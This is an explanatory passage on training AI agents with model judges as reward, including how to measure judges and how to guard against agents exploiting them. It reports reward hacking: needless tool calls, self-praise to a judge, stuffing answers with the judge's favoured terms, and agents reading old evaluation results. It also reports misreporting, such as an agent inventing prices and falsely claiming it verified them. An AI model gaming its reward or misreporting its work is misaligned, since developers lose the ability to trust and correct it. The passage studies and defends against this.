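The ranking score is (1 + τ) / 2, where τ is Kendall's tau-b, a measure of how well two orderings agree. In the example, τ is 0.41. With only pass or fail labels, a judge that ranks both successes first but gives all four attempts different scores would get a ranking score of only 0.91. Developers should therefore compare candidate judges with each other and not with a perfect 1.

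The direction score combines two error rates: the share of bad attempts with a positive advantage and the share of good attempts with a negative one. Both are 50% in the example, because training would discourage one of the two successes and encourage one of the two failures. An AUROC of 0.75 doesn't show how high these error rates are.

The size score is

1 − (mean squared error of the advantages) / (variance of the correct advantages)

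with a minimum of 0. Here the mean squared error is 0.8 and the variance is 1, which gives 0.2. The repeatability score is 1 minus four times the average variance across repeated runs. If every score moved up or down by 0.1, the variance would be 0.01 and the result 0.96.

*AgentOmnia* combines the five scores into a weighted total and sets a minimum for each score. Without the minimums, a judge that pushes the agent in the wrong direction could make up for it with an excellent repeatability score.

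### Agents that learn to please the judge

A judge can pass all these checks and still fail later, because the agent changes during training. The agent may start to produce trajectories that get higher scores from the judge without being any better.

The preference for needless tool calls, one of the biases that Wang and colleagues found, shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks a question that none of the agent's tools can help with, and the agent makes eight attempts. Six answer directly and score 0.60. Two run an irrelevant search first and score 0.65. Under GRPO, the direct answers get an advantage of −0.58 and the attempts with a search get 1.73. The advantages would be the same if the gap between the scores were 0.5 instead of 0.05, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the gap. Training therefore makes the searches more common, however slight the judge's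 preference. Once every attempt includes a search, the judge may favour those with two.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't understand the judge, because random variation produces the searches and the reward reinforces them. Wang and colleagues warn of this risk but didn't measure it by training an agent.

Before agents were common, researchers had already identified the general problem that optimising a learned reward can make the true objective worse. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) traces this finding to Skalse and colleagues in 2022 and Gao and colleagues in 2023. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) notes that in the 2023 experiments, the effect changed smoothly with the size of the reward model.

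Recent work reports similar behaviour in systems closer to today's agents:

- *Proof-of-Use* (2025) found that research agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to exploit the reward through the way they called their tools.
- *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict what an environment will return, found that the model learned to praise its own output to a model judge.
- In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that rewrote an agent's prompt learned to fill the agent's explanations with the judge's favourite terms. The scores rose, but the explanations were no better.
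- *AgentOmnia* describes an agent that invented prices for groceries missing from a list and then falsely claimed to have verified the total.

These reports show that exploitation occurs, but not how often it would affect a judge trained on whole trajectories. In the SWE-RM results, an agent trained only on the judge's scores did about as well on independent tests as one trained on the tests themselves. This is some evidence that a good judge can withstand at least one training run of that length.

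Judges that reason before scoring may be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that chat models trained with non-reasoning judges exploited the reward severely, while those trained with reasoning judges scored higher with both the training judge and a separate, stronger one. But the stronger judge was also a language model, so the chat models may have learned to exploit both. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* describes a study by Zhou in which training raised the judge's pass rate on maths problems while accuracy stayed flat. The errors carried over to judges from other model families, which makes a second model judge a weak check on the first.

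A developer can look for a judge's likely weaknesses in advance. In experiments on maths answers, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) predicted which flaw a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model already produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted it. For an agent, this suggests having people label a few hundred of its ordinary trajectories and paying most attention to flaws that are both common and often accepted by the judge.

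### Mixing rewards

The most direct defence is to base part of the reward on a check that the agent can't sway with persuasive output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses a rule-based check for a fraction of the reward, and SWE-RM's combined formula uses tests in the same way. *AgentOmnia* sends each trajectory to rules, to a judge with a rubric, or to both, depending on the task. If a rule fails to run, a model judge takes over. Developers should count how often this happens, because an agent could earn lenient scores by producing output that breaks the checker.

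Rules protect only the parts of the agent's behaviour that they check. Even if a program checks the flight booking, the agent could learn to write reassuring messages that raise the judge's score. To discourage needless tool calls, a developer could subtract a small amount from the reward for each call that repeats an earlier one. Penalising all calls would be riskier, because it would also discourage useful searches.

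Using several judges helps less than one might expect because the judges can share errors, as labelling panels do. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* notes that combining reward models reduces exploitation of them but doesn't eliminate it.

The agent also mustn't be able to access the evaluation. In early runs for *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents with file access worked in folders that still held the results of earlier evaluations. Running each attempt in a clean, isolated environment prevents this.

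### Labelling fresh trajectories

A rising reward can mean that the agent is improving or only that it has learned to get higher scores from the judge. To tell which, the developer has to compare the judge's verdicts with an independent source of truth throughout training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) treats a fall in the judge's agreement with the correct answers during training as exploitation. The same measure works for agents if people or tests label new trajectories at regular intervals.

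The developer should draw some of these trajectories at random, to get fair estimates of the judge's error rates, and some from those with the highest rewards, where exploitation is most likely to show up. If people find that 15 of 100 randomly chosen trajectories the judge passed were failures, the true share is probably between about 9% and 23%. That is precise enough to detect a rise from 5% at the start.

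*AgentOmnia* uses a language model to sort suspicious high-reward trajectories into real exploitation, ordinary judging errors, faults in the environment, and rubrics that are too lenient, each of which needs a different fix. In one case, the agent chose a set of suppliers that matched the best possible answer, but it claimed to have proved this without checking the alternatives. A reward based only on the result would have reinforced the unfounded claim.

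The same analysis can suggest better rewards. On some of *AgentOmnia*'s tasks, up to 10% of tool calls had faults such as missing arguments or tools that don't exist, and over 70% of these were in failed runs, so the team considered explicitly rewarding valid calls. Agents that failed also often repeated calls until they ran out of room instead of asking the user for missing information.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates part of this work. At fixed intervals during training, a language model reads a sample of recent attempts, looks for exploitation in those that training is reinforcing, and writes new criteria to penalise it. The judge applies these criteria from the next batch on. This is faster than collecting labels, but it can find only patterns the language model recognises as faults.

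### Retraining the judge

Eventually the agent may behave so differently from the agents in the judge's training data that new penalties aren't enough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls this shift a key cause of exploitation and describes methods that update the judge along with the agent. WebRL, a training method for web agents, does this by training its reward model on trajectories from the agent's current policy, according to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026).

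A developer can add the newly labelled trajectories to the old training set and retrain the judge. A judge trained only on the latest failures may stop catching earlier ones, and the agent could return to them. The new judge should also pass a test on tasks that neither version has seen. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 projects used to adjust its prompt, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

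The judge can supply some of the new labels itself, using the self-labelling method described earlier. When Gan and colleagues applied this method to a judge already trained on tool-use dialogues, the judge labelled 296 of 2,200 new trajectories as failures, all correctly. Training on these raised the share it could safely reject from 29.3% to 34.3%, and a second round raised it only to 34.7%. The method works for obvious failures but can't reveal exploitation, because an agent that fools the judge gets high scores. Trajectories that exploit the judge need labels from people or tests.

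Repeated retraining has limits too. *Proof-of-Use* notes that in earlier work with chat models, each round of retraining reduced exploitation, but with diminishing returns. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that the agent and the judge may adapt to each other until the exploitation is only harder to see, and that judges still need human preferences from outside the training loop. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* calls robustness under long training an open problem.

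A new judge also doesn't undo what the agent has already learned. If needless searches now appear in every attempt, all eight attempts in a group may get the same low score, and GRPO then can't train the agent to stop searching needlessly. It is usually better to continue training with the new judge from a checkpoint saved before the habit spread. The new judge scores on a different scale, so the developer can't compare its rewards with the old ones. To tell whether the agent has improved, the developer needs a fixed set of tasks graded by tests or people.
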